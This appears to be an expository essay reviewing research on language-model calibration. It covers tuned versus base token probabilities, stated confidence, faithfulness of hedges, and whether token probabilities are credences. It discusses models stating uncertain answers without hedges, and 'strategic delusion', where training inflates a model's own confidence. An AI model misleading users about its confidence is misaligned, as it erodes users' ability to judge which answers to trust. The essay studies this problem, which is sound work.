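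Wagner and Abend give the example of asking when a man named Mark Bils was born. One model answers "March 22, 1958." Another gives the same date but adds that it isn't sure. If neither model has a better candidate, both should give this date every time. The hedge conveys the second model's doubt, so the probability of generating the date doesn't have to convey it. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024) compared how decisively models word their answers with how probable those answers are, found large gaps, and concluded that models convey their uncertainty poorly. Wagner and Abend consider that conclusion unwarranted.

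Wagner and Abend make the same complaint about a study by Hu and Levy (2023), which compared a model's probabilities for the word after "The keys to the cabinet" with its probabilities when asked which word is most likely to come next. After the bare phrase, the probabilities of "are", "is" and every other word should match their frequencies in ordinary text. The question has one best answer, which should get a probability close to 1. Hu and Levy took the mismatch as a shortcoming, but Wagner and Abend think even a perfect model would show it. They also list work by Kadavath and colleagues, and a proof that calibrated models must hallucinate, as examples of treating output probabilities as confidence. Given this confusion, they write, the general finding that instruction tuning hurts calibration is "not surprising".

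The argument works well for a model that gives the same answer every time, because a probability near 1 then shows only that the model consistently gives that answer. It works less well when a model's answers vary. If no date appears in more than 40% of a model's replies to a question about someone's birth date, at most 40% of those replies can be right, whatever the probabilities represent. If the model states each date without hedging, it misleads most of the people who ask. Yona and colleagues' method, which compares a model's wording with its output probabilities, can therefore detect a real fault, even though a high probability doesn't prove that the model is confident.

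### Giving the probability as the answer

Wagner and Abend recommend that the model output a distribution over outcomes rather than a single outcome, which they call second-order prediction. If asked about the coin, the model would write "heads 60%, tails 40%".

Stating probabilities in the answer suits a tuned model, because sharpening the token distribution does not make the stated probabilities less accurate. "Heads 60%" can be the best response, and the model can give it with a token probability of 1, because all the uncertainty is in the content of the answer. But training favours the correct report only if the reward is a proper scoring rule or close to one, and general human approval is not.

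The 2025 version of the paper lists several practical difficulties. Complicated distributions are hard to express in words, the reported numbers need not add up to one, and models are sensitive to irrelevant details such as the order of the options. A model must also infer something its training text does not directly contain, which takes extensive further training. Christiano had expected a tuned model's stated probability to work less well than the base model's logprobs. Wagner and Abend object that the base model's logprobs describe text, which is a biased record of the world.

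Some evidence favours their recommendation. *Evaluating language models as risk scores* (NeurIPS 2024) tested 17 models on five prediction tasks. Tuned models' probabilities for multiple-choice answers were overconfident, and tuning pushed them towards the extremes regardless of how uncertain the outcomes were. Asking the models to state a probability in words instead substantially improved calibration for every tuned model.

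Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether such reports are related to how a model behaves. They gave models 16 different requests about each of 500 cases in each of three domains: kidney disease screening, a game of hidden roles called Werewolf, and the results of social science experiments. Some requests asked for a probability, others for a decision or a bet. For highly capable models, a single number inferred from one kind of response predicted the other kind well, ranking pairs of cases correctly about 80% to 95% of the time. The models' written probabilities measured this number relatively well. The reports are therefore informative about behavior, but a model can act consistently on a probability that is wrong.

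The probabilities a model reports can also be incomplete. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, asked models for the probability of a diagnosis and, in a separate conversation, for a clinical decision. The decisions contained information about the patient's true condition that the stated probabilities lacked, although the difference was small for the strongest models.

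*Express Your Doubts* goes too far in calling second-order prediction "the only theoretically sound method". Dixon (2026) describes another in *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities*. In his clinical illustration, a model gives "urgent review" a probability of 0.45 and "immediate escalation" 0.15. Both phrases mean that the case is urgent, so he adds them to get 0.60. He then uses cases with known answers to learn how such totals relate to the actual probability of urgency. In the illustration, a total of 0.60 corresponds to an actual probability of 0.51. In experiments on financial text and on simulations with exactly known probabilities, this procedure did better than the confidence numbers that the same models wrote out.

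Dixon agrees with Wagner and Abend that raw word probabilities are not the probabilities of events. He treats them as instrument readings, which are useful once the instrument is calibrated. His method needs a fixed list of possible states and a set of cases with trustworthy answers, and its results still depended on the order of the evidence. For an open question about an unfamiliar subject, asking the model may be the only practical choice.

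### Base models and exam questions

According to Wagner and Abend, phrasing a prompt as a question calls for a best guess, and worked examples strengthen the effect. If so, base models should be overconfident on questions even before tuning. But in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, they mostly weren't, even with five worked examples before each question.

The distinction between seen and unseen outcomes can account for this. An exam question on a web page usually comes with the right answer, written by someone who had the answer key. That writer is in the same position as the person who watched the coin land. Only the model is uncertain, and log loss fits its probabilities to how often each answer is the one in the key. If anything, five correct examples show that the answers come from someone well informed rather than someone guessing.

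So the test is consistent with the framework, but it contradicts the rule that questions call for best guesses. The right reading of a base model's token probability depends on whether the people who wrote similar text knew the answers. If they did, treating the probability as a forecast is not a category error, and OpenAI's graph of the base GPT-4 was a meaningful measurement. Tuning then made token probabilities unreliable as forecasts.

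This explanation suggests that a base model should be poorly calibrated on questions whose answers seldom appear in text. *Evaluating language models as risk scores* partly supports this. Base models were miscalibrated on its prediction tasks, but they consistently overestimated the uncertainty. Training on text full of best guesses would have made them overconfident instead. The text behind those predictions probably doesn't resemble what either the coin-watcher or the guesser would write.

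### Between a forecast and a best guess

Tuned models rarely match the ideal of putting all the probability on one response. In the earlier example, reward training with a heavy KL penalty raised the favoured answer from 70% to 78%. That is too high as a forecast, and sampling answers at that rate is still nine points less accurate than always giving the favoured answer.

Yamin and colleagues' "perturbed utility maximizer" describes such cases. This agent chooses the probabilities of its actions by weighing expected utility against a penalty that depends on those probabilities, such as a KL penalty. If it has two actions and one is better when a claim is true, it becomes more likely to take that action as its belief in the claim grows, but the probability that it takes the action need not equal the probability it assigns to the claim. A partly sharpened token probability can therefore carry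 information about a belief without being equal to it.

An older set of results shows how much information can remain in miscalibrated probabilities. Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024), in *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, tested 14 chat models on five multiple-choice datasets. Most were clearly overconfident. GPT-4 Turbo, the most accurate model, gave a right answer a higher probability than a wrong one about 86% of the time. A pure best-guesser could not do this, because it would give all its answers, right or wrong, a probability of 1. Across the 14 models, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones rose with accuracy (a correlation of 0.83), while calibration error showed no clear relation to accuracy.

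Wagner and Abend's argument gives a reason to expect overconfidence but no estimate of how much. *Language Models Struggle With Numeric Calibration* (2025), by researchers at the AI company Kensho, includes a case similar to the coin example. The model has to supply the colour of a marble that a boy has blindly taken from a bag of 98 blue and 99 red ones. GPT-4o put 99.7% of its probability on red, although always saying red would improve accuracy by only a quarter of a percentage point over an even split. With a reward of one point per correct guess, the weight β on the KL penalty would have to be about 0.0009 to produce 99.7%. A crude habit of picking the larger number seems at least as likely an explanation.

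The marble sentence is not a question, either. Its narrator knows the colour, so by Wagner and Abend's criteria the probabilities should be nearly even. Their argument excuses GPT-4o only if a tuned model may treat every prompt as a request for its best guess. In *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts*, Lovering and colleagues (2024) argue that output probabilities should match the odds a text implies. They concede that one user might never notice a failure, since a single red marble is consistent with fair odds, but note that it may matter across many users or repeated requests.

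Tuned models can also be underconfident, as *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* found on grade-school arithmetic with step-by-step reasoning. With this kind of reasoning, a model's most common answer can be right almost every time and still make up well under 100% of its samples. A policy that always gave its best answer would score higher than one that samples this way.

Overconfidence can also come from details of training unrelated to the difference between guessing and forecasting. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, trained models to predict outcomes that involve chance, including the results of biological experiments. GRPO made the predicted probabilities overconfident, while two other reinforcement learning methods produced well-calibrated ones. GRPO's overconfidence came from dividing each group's rewards by their standard deviation, and removing that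 step fixed the problem.

Suppose, for example, that an event has a 70% chance, the reward is the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, and a group contains two forecasts, 65% and 75%. When the event happens, the higher forecast scores better by 0.14. When it doesn't, the lower one scores better by 0.34. Weighted by 70% and 30%, these advantages almost cancel, so the forecasts stay centred near 70%. Dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards makes the two advantages equal in size. The higher forecast then scores better 70% of the time and worse 30% of the time, by the same margin, so training pushes the forecast towards 100%. The division therefore makes a proper scoring rule reward overconfidence in the likelier outcome, and it distorts the model's reported probabilities, which are the output Wagner and Abend recommend.

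### What calibration is worth if nobody owes it

People can accept Wagner and Abend's account of training and still regret its result. Xie and colleagues agree that reinforcement learning sets probabilities to maximize reward rather than to match frequencies, but they call the outcome "severe miscalibration". They want to use a model's probabilities to detect its errors, so it matters little to them that the training objective doesn't require calibration.

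Plaut and colleagues tested one such use. A model gained one point for a right answer, lost $c$ points for a wrong one, and got zero for declining to answer. If the model's probability $p$ of being right is calibrated, its best rule is to answer when $p - c(1-p)$ is above zero, or equivalently when $p$ is above $c/(1+c)$. The threshold is 1/2 when a wrong answer loses one point and 2/3 when it loses two. These thresholds are too low for an overconfident model. Plaut and colleagues instead chose a threshold using 20 questions with known answers, and declining to answer below it improved scores substantially at both penalties.

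Twenty labelled questions are easy to get for a standard test but harder to get when nobody yet knows the answers, as with next year's events or a new kind of patient. A threshold chosen on one subject also may not suit another. Wagner and Abend could reply that the user should ask the model for a probability and apply the rule to that. This would work as well as calibrated token probabilities if the reported number were calibrated, but their argument doesn't guarantee that it will be.

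## The argument that calibrated uncertainty is part of honesty

People who want models to stay calibrated usually appeal to honesty. They argue that a model that may well be wrong should let its users know. Researchers made this argument about what models tell people, before OpenAI published its GPT-4 graphs. Applying it to the token probabilities that OpenAI measured requires a further argument.

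### How calibration became part of honesty

Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, proposed that an aligned AI should be helpful, honest and harmless. They wrote that an honest AI should give accurate information and be calibrated, so that when it claims 80% confidence it is right 80% of the time. It should also express its uncertainty without misleading anyone, and be honest about its abilities, its knowledge and, ideally, whatever it can access of its internal state. Imitating the answers of a humble and honest expert is not enough, because a model that copies people might imply, for instance, that it can book a flight.

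Askell and colleagues also thought that honesty is more objective than helpfulness or harmlessness, and that developers might therefore be able to train parts of it, such as calibration on factual claims, without human raters. A program can score a claim made with 80% confidence against an answer key, while a human rater may favor the claim because it sounds confident.

In *Truthful AI*, Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) distinguish honesty from truthfulness. An honest AI never asserts what it doesn't believe, and a truthful AI rarely states falsehoods. Neither definition includes calibration, which they list instead among the qualities that make a system "broadly truthful", along with openness about the limits of its knowledge and not using true statements to mislead. So a model that sincerely believed all its mistakes would count as honest on their definition, however bad its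 calibration.

They prefer truthfulness as a public standard, partly because checking an AI's honesty requires knowing what it believes, and it is unclear what beliefs, if any, a language model has. They also worry about "strategic delusion". If developers reward a false statement and penalize insincerity, training can make the model believe the falsehood. The same could happen to confidence. Suppose raters like answers that claim 95% confidence, the model's internal estimate is 70%, and developers penalize any gap between stated and internal confidence. Training can close the gap by raising the internal estimate to 95%, and the model will then sincerely report unwarranted confidence.

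Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, call a model honest if it can communicate in natural language everything it represents internally, without misrepresenting any of it. They distinguish confidence expressed in words from token probabilities. A person who says a vaccine will probably work is expressing confidence about the vaccine, not about the string "vaccine".

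### What the companies ask for

Anthropic describes the character and behaviour it wants from its model Claude in a document it calls a constitution. In the January 2026 version, Anthropic tells Claude to be calibrated and open about its own confidence and reasoning. The honesty rules apply only to sincere assertions, so a role-play or persuasive essay that a user requests does not count as a lie.

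OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec around five values in October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the company wants models to use good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. One of the values is honesty and transparency, which means being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). The February 2025 version had listed "Express uncertainty" as a guideline, as *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* records. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) explains that guidelines are weak defaults that context can override, and considers the new Spec similar to the old one in philosophy and practice.

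Both of these requirements concern what a model communicates, not its token probabilities. A model could meet them while giving every answer a token probability close to 1, as long as those answers stated its uncertainty.

### Three demands that can come apart

"Calibrated uncertainty" can mean at least three things: calibrated token probabilities, calibrated stated confidence, or faithful stated confidence. Stated confidence is faithful if it matches the estimate the model relies on, even if that estimate is poor. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) stresses the difference between faithfulness, which compares a model's words with its own confidence, and calibration in the usual sense, which compares confidence with the facts.

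Each of these invented models meets exactly one of the demands:

| What the model does | Token probability of its answer | Estimate it relies on | Stated confidence | Answers right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always claims certainty | 70% | 70% | 100% | 70% |
| States its average accuracy | nearly 100% | 90% on half the questions, 30% on the rest | 60% | 60% |
| Reports a mistaken estimate | nearly 100% | 90% | 90% | 60% |

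The model that always claims certainty has calibrated token probabilities but overstates its confidence to readers. The model that states its average is calibrated in what it says, because 60% of its "60% sure" answers are right, but it hides which half of its answers deserve trust. The last model honestly reports an estimate that is far too high.

The middle row resembles a problem that Lin and colleagues noticed in their own experiment. They trained GPT-3, an OpenAI base model, to state its confidence in its answers to arithmetic problems. They used GPT-3's accuracy on each type of problem as the correct confidence for training answers of that type. They point out that this could assign low confidence to "10 × 10 = 100", because GPT-3 got most two-digit multiplications wrong. A model that learned only these averages would be calibrated on two-digit multiplication as a whole but underconfident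 in the easy cases.

Lin and colleagues also point out that a model could become calibrated by imitating a calibrated person. Suppose a doctor is right about 80% of the diagnoses she gives with 80% confidence. A model that copies both her diagnoses and her percentages will be as well calibrated as she is, even where its own estimate is 50%. Copying only the percentages wouldn't work, because they describe her accuracy and not the model's. Arithmetic was a good test because GPT-3's abilities there differed so much from people's that human expressions of confidence would have been a poor guide to its accuracy. Simple cues such as the size of the numbers also didn't explain its stated confidence. They concluded that a model with good calibration across diverse questions is unlikely to be misrepresenting its confidence.

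That inference gets stronger as the questions get more varied, but remains indirect. Anyone with an answer key can check whether stated confidence is calibrated, but checking whether it is faithful requires other evidence of what the model relies on, such as its internal representations or its decisions. The two demands are easy to treat as one because a model with calibrated estimates and faithful reports also has calibrated reports.

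### The case for calibrated token probabilities

Someone who cares about honesty has a good reason to want calibrated token probabilities, although none of the honesty papers requires them. A stated confidence is part of the answer, so any training that makes answers more pleasing can distort it. An outsider with access to the final layer can read the token probabilities without asking the model how confident it is.

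A model might say it is 95% sure of a drug dose but give that dose a token probability of 55%. If its token probabilities are usually calibrated, the mismatch is a reason to look the dose up. Once tuning has pushed nearly all token probabilities towards 1, a claim of 95% will look consistent with them whether or not the dose is right.

Evans and colleagues support this argument, perhaps more than they intended. They note that without reliable tools for looking inside an AI, people can evaluate its statements about itself only through indirect evidence, such as whether it acts on the beliefs it claims to have. Calibrated token probabilities are already a modest tool for looking inside. They could even help detect strategic delusion. If training has raised both a model's internal estimate and its stated confidence to 95%, the two will match, but comparing them with the base model's 70% would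 still show that something had changed.

Pretraining corrects token probabilities directly, through log loss, but the percentages a model writes in its sentences are not corrected this way unless developers collect examples of stated confidence and score them against the facts.

The GPT-3 experiment shows how far direct training can carry. Besides teaching the model to state a percentage, Lin and colleagues used log loss to train it to label its own answers true or false, and then took the probability of "True" as its confidence. All the training used addition and subtraction. These are the average gaps between probability and accuracy on two new kinds of problem, in percentage points:

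| Source of the probability | Problems with several correct answers | Multiplication and division |
|---|---|---|
| Stated percentage, after training | 16.4 | 19.0 |
| Probability of "True", after training | 38.4 | 7.1 |
| Probability of the answer itself, no training | 33.7 | 9.4 |
| One fixed probability for every problem | 31.1 | 8.5 |

The token probabilities were much better calibrated than the stated percentages on multiplication and division, but worse than a fixed number on problems with several correct answers. Direct training therefore didn't make them dependable on unfamiliar problems. The stated percentages weren't dependable either, since their calibration gap on multiplication and division was more than twice that of a fixed number.

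Part of the failure arises because a token probability measures how likely the model is to give a particular answer, rather than how likely that answer is to be correct. One problem was to name any prime number below 208. There are 46, so a model that chose evenly among them would give each a probability of about 2% and always be right. Its token probabilities would make it look severely underconfident, even though it could honestly and accurately add "I'm certain." The probability of "True" avoids this because it concerns whether the answer is correct, but Lin and colleagues suspect that in their experiment it had overfitted to the training problems.

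A tuned model's token probabilities are only a partly independent check on its words, because reward training changes both and can favour an agreeable answer in both. An auditor gets the most independent signal from the base model, which few outsiders can use unless the developer releases it.

### Whether a flat answer misleads

A defender of tuned models can grant all of this and still deny that it is a matter of honesty. Honesty concerns what a speaker asserts, and token probabilities are the odds of asserting it. Suppose a witness's voice used to waver when she was unsure, and she has since learned to speak steadily. The court has lost a useful sign of her uncertainty, but she hasn't started lying. Similarly, an auditor may regret losing calibrated token probabilities without accusing the model of dishonesty.

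This reply defends the token probabilities, but the model's assertions are still open to criticism. Suppose a model is 70% sure of answer A and always says "A" without a hedge. *Truthful AI* defines honesty in terms of all-or-nothing belief, so whether the model is honest depends on whether being 70% sure counts as believing A. Lin and colleagues require only that a model be able to communicate what it represents, so a flat "A" could pass if the model answers "about 70%" when someone asks how sure it is. Evans and colleagues propose a stricter standard for truthfulness, under which a statement that is more than 50% likely to be true could still be unacceptable if its wording suggested much more confidence than was warranted.

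How much confidence a flat answer suggests depends on the situation. If an exam allows only a letter, a reader can infer from "A" only that it is the model's best guess. In a conversation, the model can express doubt with one more word, as in Christiano's preferred answer, "probably A", so a drug dose given without a warning suggests that none is needed.

Such words make a large difference to people. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on an answer depending on the phrase that introduced it:

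| Introduction to the answer | How often people relied on it |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I believe it's" | 64% |
| "I'm pretty confident it's" | 84% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

The gap of 32 points between "pretty sure" and "pretty confident" suggests that a model can choose its words carefully and still give the wrong impression. A percentage is less ambiguous, but it can discourage the listener from looking further. Evans and colleagues imagine an AI announcing that it has considered all the evidence and that God is exactly 72% likely to exist. The AI is unsure whether God exists but very confident that 72% is the right probability, which leaves the listener little reason to investigate. They also expect constant caveats to irritate users, who might come to ignore them as they ignore terms of service.

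A user who knows the model's track record is harder to mislead, but the track record doesn't show which answers are less certain. If 70% of the answers a model states without qualification are right, the user can give each one a 70% chance of being right. But suppose the model assigns a 95% probability to half of those answers and 45% to the rest. The user's 70% is then correct on average, but too low for the first group and too high for the second, and only the model can tell the groups apart. Openness about the limits of its knowledge would require it to tell the user which answers it is less sure of.

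A model that is 70% sure of "A" misleads the listener if it answers "A" without a hedge when the listener could reasonably have expected one. Users need it to say "probably A". Restoring the token probability to 70% would not help, because three users in ten would then get "B", also without a hedge.

### Measuring the gap between wording and confidence

Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, tried to measure how often models leave such hedges out. Their score compares two numbers for each answer. Decisiveness is the probability a listener would give the claim, judging only by how the model worded it. Intrinsic confidence comes from asking the same question 20 more times and counting the share of answers that don't contradict the first. For a single claim,

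$$\text{faithfulness} = 1 - \lvert \text{decisiveness} - \text{confidence} \rvert.$$

If 8 of the 20 new answers contradict the original, the confidence is 0.6. An unhedged answer has a decisiveness of 1 and scores 0.6, while a hedge that a listener would take to mean 60% gets the full score of 1. Another model, Google's Gemini Ultra, judged the wording and the contradictions. Its confidence scores correlated at 0.97 with the researchers' judgments on 100 examples.

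Yona and colleagues tested three Gemini models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on real user queries and on questions about often obscure people and things. They averaged the scores so that every level of confidence counted equally, and on this measure a model that never hedges scores about 0.5. With an ordinary prompt, no model hedged, and the scores ranged from 0.52 to 0.57. Instructions to express uncertainty raised a few scores, to at most 0.70 for Gemini Ultra and 0.63 for GPT-4. The hedges were only weakly related to confidence. Models hedged some answers that they gave consistently, and stated others without hedging even though their answers varied when the question was repeated.

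The score of 0.70 is less impressive than it seems. If a model's confidence is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and it words every answer as though it were 50% sure, it is off by 0.25 on average and scores 0.75. That is higher than any model in the study, yet its wording doesn't help readers tell which answers to trust. *MetaFaith* (2025), a later study that uses the same score, adds a rank correlation between wording and confidence, which a uniform hedge cannot improve.

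The scores also leave out questions that a model declined to answer. Models declined about 1% of questions with the ordinary prompt and 10% when told to express uncertainty. Evans and colleagues consider declining a legitimate way to handle uncertainty, but the scores give models no credit for it.

In *Express Your Doubts*, Wagner and Abend object to how the study measures confidence. The study defines a model's confidence as the consistency of its answers, then concludes that the model's wording misrepresents its confidence. That conclusion follows only if consistency is the same as confidence, which Wagner and Abend deny.

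Suppose a model that always gives its best guess is 70% sure of a birth date. It gives that date in all 20 repetitions, so its measured confidence is 1. It gets a perfect score if it states the date flatly, but only 0.7 if it adds that it is about 70% sure, which would count as unnecessary hedging in the study. Reward training could therefore raise a model's faithfulness score just by making its answers more consistent, even if the model still stated every guess as a fact.

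The objection undermines the finding that models hedge when they are confident, because a consistent model may have good reason to hedge. It is a weaker objection to the finding that models state answers flatly when their repeated answers disagree, since contradictory answers can't all be right. But Yona and colleagues scored the answer produced by always taking the most likely next token, which can be right more often than the repeated answers agree with it. We therefore can't show that its flat wording misled anyone without also knowing how often it was correct. *MetaFaith* does measure separately how well consistency matches accuracy.

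Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, turned the idea into a training method. They took a tuned model's own answers, added hedges that reflected how much its answers varied, and trained the model on the result. The model learned to hedge more faithfully without changing how often it gave each answer. But the hedges reflect only that variation, so if reward training had already made the model give the same answer every time, the method would teach it to sound certain.

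## Whether a token probability can be read as a degree of belief

Philosophers call a degree of belief a credence, so someone whose credence in rain is 0.7 is 70% sure that it will rain. A token probability is the probability a model assigns to a piece of text, and treating it as a credence requires an argument. Much of the dispute over calibration assumes that a base model has beliefs, that its token probabilities show how strong they are, and that tuning distorts them. An auditor who compares a tuned model's claim of 95% with the base model's 70% relies on these assumptions, as does anyone who takes the tuned model's sharper probabilities as a sign that it has become overconfident.

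In *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, Keeling and Street (2024) find the argument for attributing credences, or degrees of belief, to language models incomplete. They argue that scientists who make such attributions generally mean them literally, and that these credences plausibly exist, though the evidence is inconclusive. Even if the credences exist, they argue, current ways of measuring them may not track them, in which case the published attributions are generally false.

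### What researchers mean by a model's confidence

Keeling and Street reject two non-literal readings of claims like "The model is 75% sure that Fincher directed *Fight Club*." The first reading is that the claim is shorthand for a fact about which token comes next. They reject it because researchers attribute credences about all sorts of subjects, not just about the next word. The second is that the claim reports a number engineers can extract and use. They reject this because of what researchers say they want the number for. If researchers wanted only a calibrated signal, a model that copied a calibrated doctor's percentages would be good enough. Lin and colleagues considered such a model potentially dishonest, which makes sense only if there is a fact about how sure the model is beyond the percentages it gives.

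So the honesty argument depends on the model having degrees of belief, but error detection doesn't. Xie and colleagues could use a model's probabilities to catch its mistakes even if the model believed nothing.

Keeling and Street use "credence" to mean a real mental state that, together with an agent's desires, explains its actions. They don't accept a model's own reports as evidence for such states, because models learn to imitate people who report having them. A better argument is that credences would explain some of what models can do. For example, a model can move through a simulated environment by typing "move left" and "move right" and then describe the layout, perhaps because it keeps track of how likely each layout is. But statistical patterns in language might also explain this ability.

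Models' internal activations also provide evidence. Researchers can train a probe, a small separate program that reads these activations, to predict better than chance whether a statement the model is processing is true. Keeling and Street reply that a desire whose strength happened to correlate with truth would give the same result. That seems far-fetched, but they also reply, more importantly for calibration, that a model could represent truth without representing it in degrees. A model that merely tagged statements as true or false might have beliefs, but it would have no 70% degree of belief for a token probability to match. Goldstein and Levinstein are more optimistic about representation in general, and their paper *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) argues that language models meet key conditions of several philosophical theories of it.

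### Three bridges from tokens to credences

If credences exist, some rule has to connect them to the output probabilities. Keeling and Street call such a rule a bridge principle and try three of them. Suppose someone asks a model "Did Fincher direct *Fight Club*?" and the final layer gives these probabilities for the next word:

| Next word | Probability |
|---|---|
| "Yes" | 0.50 |
| "yes" | 0.10 |
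| "No" | 0.20 |
| "probably" | 0.15 |
| "triangle" | 0.05 |

The simple bridge principle equates the credence in a claim $X$ with the probability of "Yes", given a prompt $s_X$ that asks the model to affirm or deny $X$:

$$cr(X) = p(\text{Yes} \mid s_X) = 0.50.$$

This can't be right, because "yes" is the same answer and a capital letter shouldn't affect how sure the model is. The additive principle therefore sums over $C_{\text{Yes}}$, the set of all tokens that mean yes:

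$$cr(X) = \sum_{t \in C_{\text{Yes}}} p(t \mid s_X) = 0.50 + 0.10 = 0.60.$$

By the same method, the credence that Fincher did not direct the film is 0.20. Credences in a claim and its denial should add up to 1, and these add up to 0.80, because the model also gave some probability to "probably" and "triangle". The normalised principle divides by the total for yes and no:

$$cr(X) = \frac{\sum_{t \in C_{\text{Yes}}} p(t \mid s_X)}{\sum_{t \in C_{\text{Yes}}} p(t \mid s_X) + \sum_{t \in C_{\text{No}}} p(t \mid s_X)} = \frac{0.60}{0.80} = 0.75.$$

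It makes sense to leave out "triangle", which expresses no attitude to the question, but "probably" does express one. Keeling and Street object that if "Yes" and "No" count because of what they mean, "probably" must count too.

One could try counting "probably" at the strength it expresses, say 70%. If "Yes" means 100% and "No" means 0%, the weighted average over the four meaningful words is 0.705/0.95, or 0.74. But this treats every "Yes" as a claim of certainty, and a speaker who is 70% sure also says yes when they have to give a best guess. Keeling and Street see no obvious way to combine how likely the model is to use a word with how much confidence the word expresses.

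How much this objection matters depends on the prompt. If all the words other than yes and no share 1% of the probability, the way one counts them can change the result by at most one percentage point. The effect is similarly small for an exam question that allows only the letters A to D, so the objection barely affects OpenAI's graph of the base GPT-4.

The problem is much more serious for a tuned model that has learned to hedge. Suppose "probably" has a probability of 0.98, "Yes" 0.015 and "No" 0.005. The normalised principle gives a credence of 0.75. Swapping the last two numbers gives 0.25, although the model says "probably" 98% of the time in both cases. The principle therefore fails for a model that answers as Christiano would like.

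### Temperature, sampling and wording

Output probabilities also depend on settings that have nothing to do with what the model has learned. If $x_k$ is the logit for token $k$, its probability at temperature $T$ is

$$p_k = \frac{e^{x_k/T}}{\sum_i e^{x_i/T}}.$$

The user picks the temperature, whereas a credence, if there is one, should be fixed by the model's weights and the prompt.

Keeling and Street suggest using the temperature that applied in training, typically $T = 1$. This makes sense for a base model, because training used log loss to score the probabilities at $T = 1$ and corrected them after each wrong prediction. If the developers had trained at $T = 2$, the probabilities at $T = 2$ would be the ones that fit the text.

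Reward training undermines this reason, even if the developer samples answers at $T = 1$ throughout. The distribution at $T = 1$ is still special, because it is the one the reward has shaped. But training now corrects the model when its answers earn too little reward, and these corrections no longer make the probabilities better estimates of anything. The temperature that recovers the original probability depends on β and on the question. A tuned model therefore has no natural temperature for measuring how sure it is, although $T = 1$ remains the natural setting for finding out what it will do.

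Even for a base model, the distribution at $T = 1$ is an estimate of which token comes next. Treating it as an estimate of whether Fincher directed the film still requires a bridge principle, which helps only if the people who wrote such text knew who the director was.

Sampling methods can also distort how often a model gives each answer over many trials. Top-k sampling draws only from the $k$ most likely tokens, and top-p sampling only from the smallest set whose total probability exceeds a threshold $p$. With the five words above, the model says "Yes" in 50% of its replies if it samples from the full distribution, in 71% under top-k with $k = 2$, and every time under top-p with $p = 0.4$. Keeling and Street recommend $p = 1$, which leaves the learned distribution unchanged. They think careful researchers can avoid both distortions, but they still see no mechanism that would make the frequencies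 of a model's answers reliably reflect its credences.

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* offers a partial explanation of why a base model's answers, grouped by meaning, come up about as often as they are right. However, the paper presents this kind of calibration as a measure of how close the model's distribution is to that of its training text. In this explanation, minimizing log loss fits the model to the text, and the text reflects the facts, so the model doesn't have to be 70% sure of anything.

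*Is This Your Final Answer?* (2026) treats a language model as a mixture of views, each with its own probability, instead of a system with one coherent view. A base model might then give A 70% because seven in ten of the writers it imitates are certain of A and the other three of B. Its probabilities could be perfectly calibrated even though none of the views in the mixture involves any doubt.

Rewording is harder to deal with than temperature or sampling, because training sets no default wording. "Did Fincher direct *Fight Club*?" and "Is it true that Fincher directed *Fight Club*?" mean the same thing, but models can give them different probabilities. Averaging over many wordings would smooth out the differences, though Keeling and Street would want an independent reason to think the average is the credence.

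People's answers depend on the wording too. *A decision theorist walks into a seminar* (Jessica, 2026) describes an audience member challenging a speaker for attributing beliefs to models. The speaker replied that it isn't clear what people's beliefs are either, or whether they are consistent. This is a fair reply to anyone who says that having beliefs requires perfect consistency. But it doesn't justify the bridge principles, since nobody identifies a person's credence with their answer to one wording of a question.

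Tuning demonstrably removes the match between a base model's token probabilities and how often its answers are correct. If Keeling and Street are right, it is too early to say that tuning destroys or hides the model's knowledge, because nobody has established that the base model's token probabilities expressed its degrees of belief.

### Looking for belief inside the model

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes looking for beliefs in the model's internal activations. Researchers usually elicit honest credences from people by offering them bets or paying them according to a proper scoring rule. A language model can't receive the money, and there is no particular reason to think it would want it. But researchers can read and alter every number inside a model, and they don't have that kind of access to a brain.

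They also answer the objection that a system trained to predict text can't be tracking the truth. They argue that a training goal doesn't determine how a system achieves it. Evolution selected people for reproducing, and people came to track the truth, in some domains and some of the time, because it helped them reproduce.

On their account, an internal representation is belief-like to the extent that it meets four standards:

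| Standard | What it requires of the representation |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | It is mostly right on questions the model should know; if it comes in degrees, it does well under a proper scoring rule |
| Coherence | It roughly obeys the laws of probability and stays the same when a sentence is reworded |
| Uniformity | Researchers can read it in the same way across different subjects |
| Use | The model relies on it to work out what to output |

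No single standard is enough. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein examined probes that other researchers had trained for accuracy alone. On common facts, the probes' accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60% once the test included negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France". Coherence alone is too easy to satisfy, because a representation of what most Westerners believe can be about as coherent as a representation of what is true. Researchers can test whether a model uses a representation by changing it and seeing whether the model's output changes. Suppose a model recommends an umbrella over a newspaper for a walk in the rain. If pushing its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood makes it recommend the newspaper, it was probably using that representation.

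Token probabilities do badly by these standards. Under the standard of use, a belief must be something the model relies on to produce its output distribution, but token probabilities are that distribution. They are also incoherent whenever a change of wording changes them. At best, they are evidence of a belief somewhere earlier in the computation.

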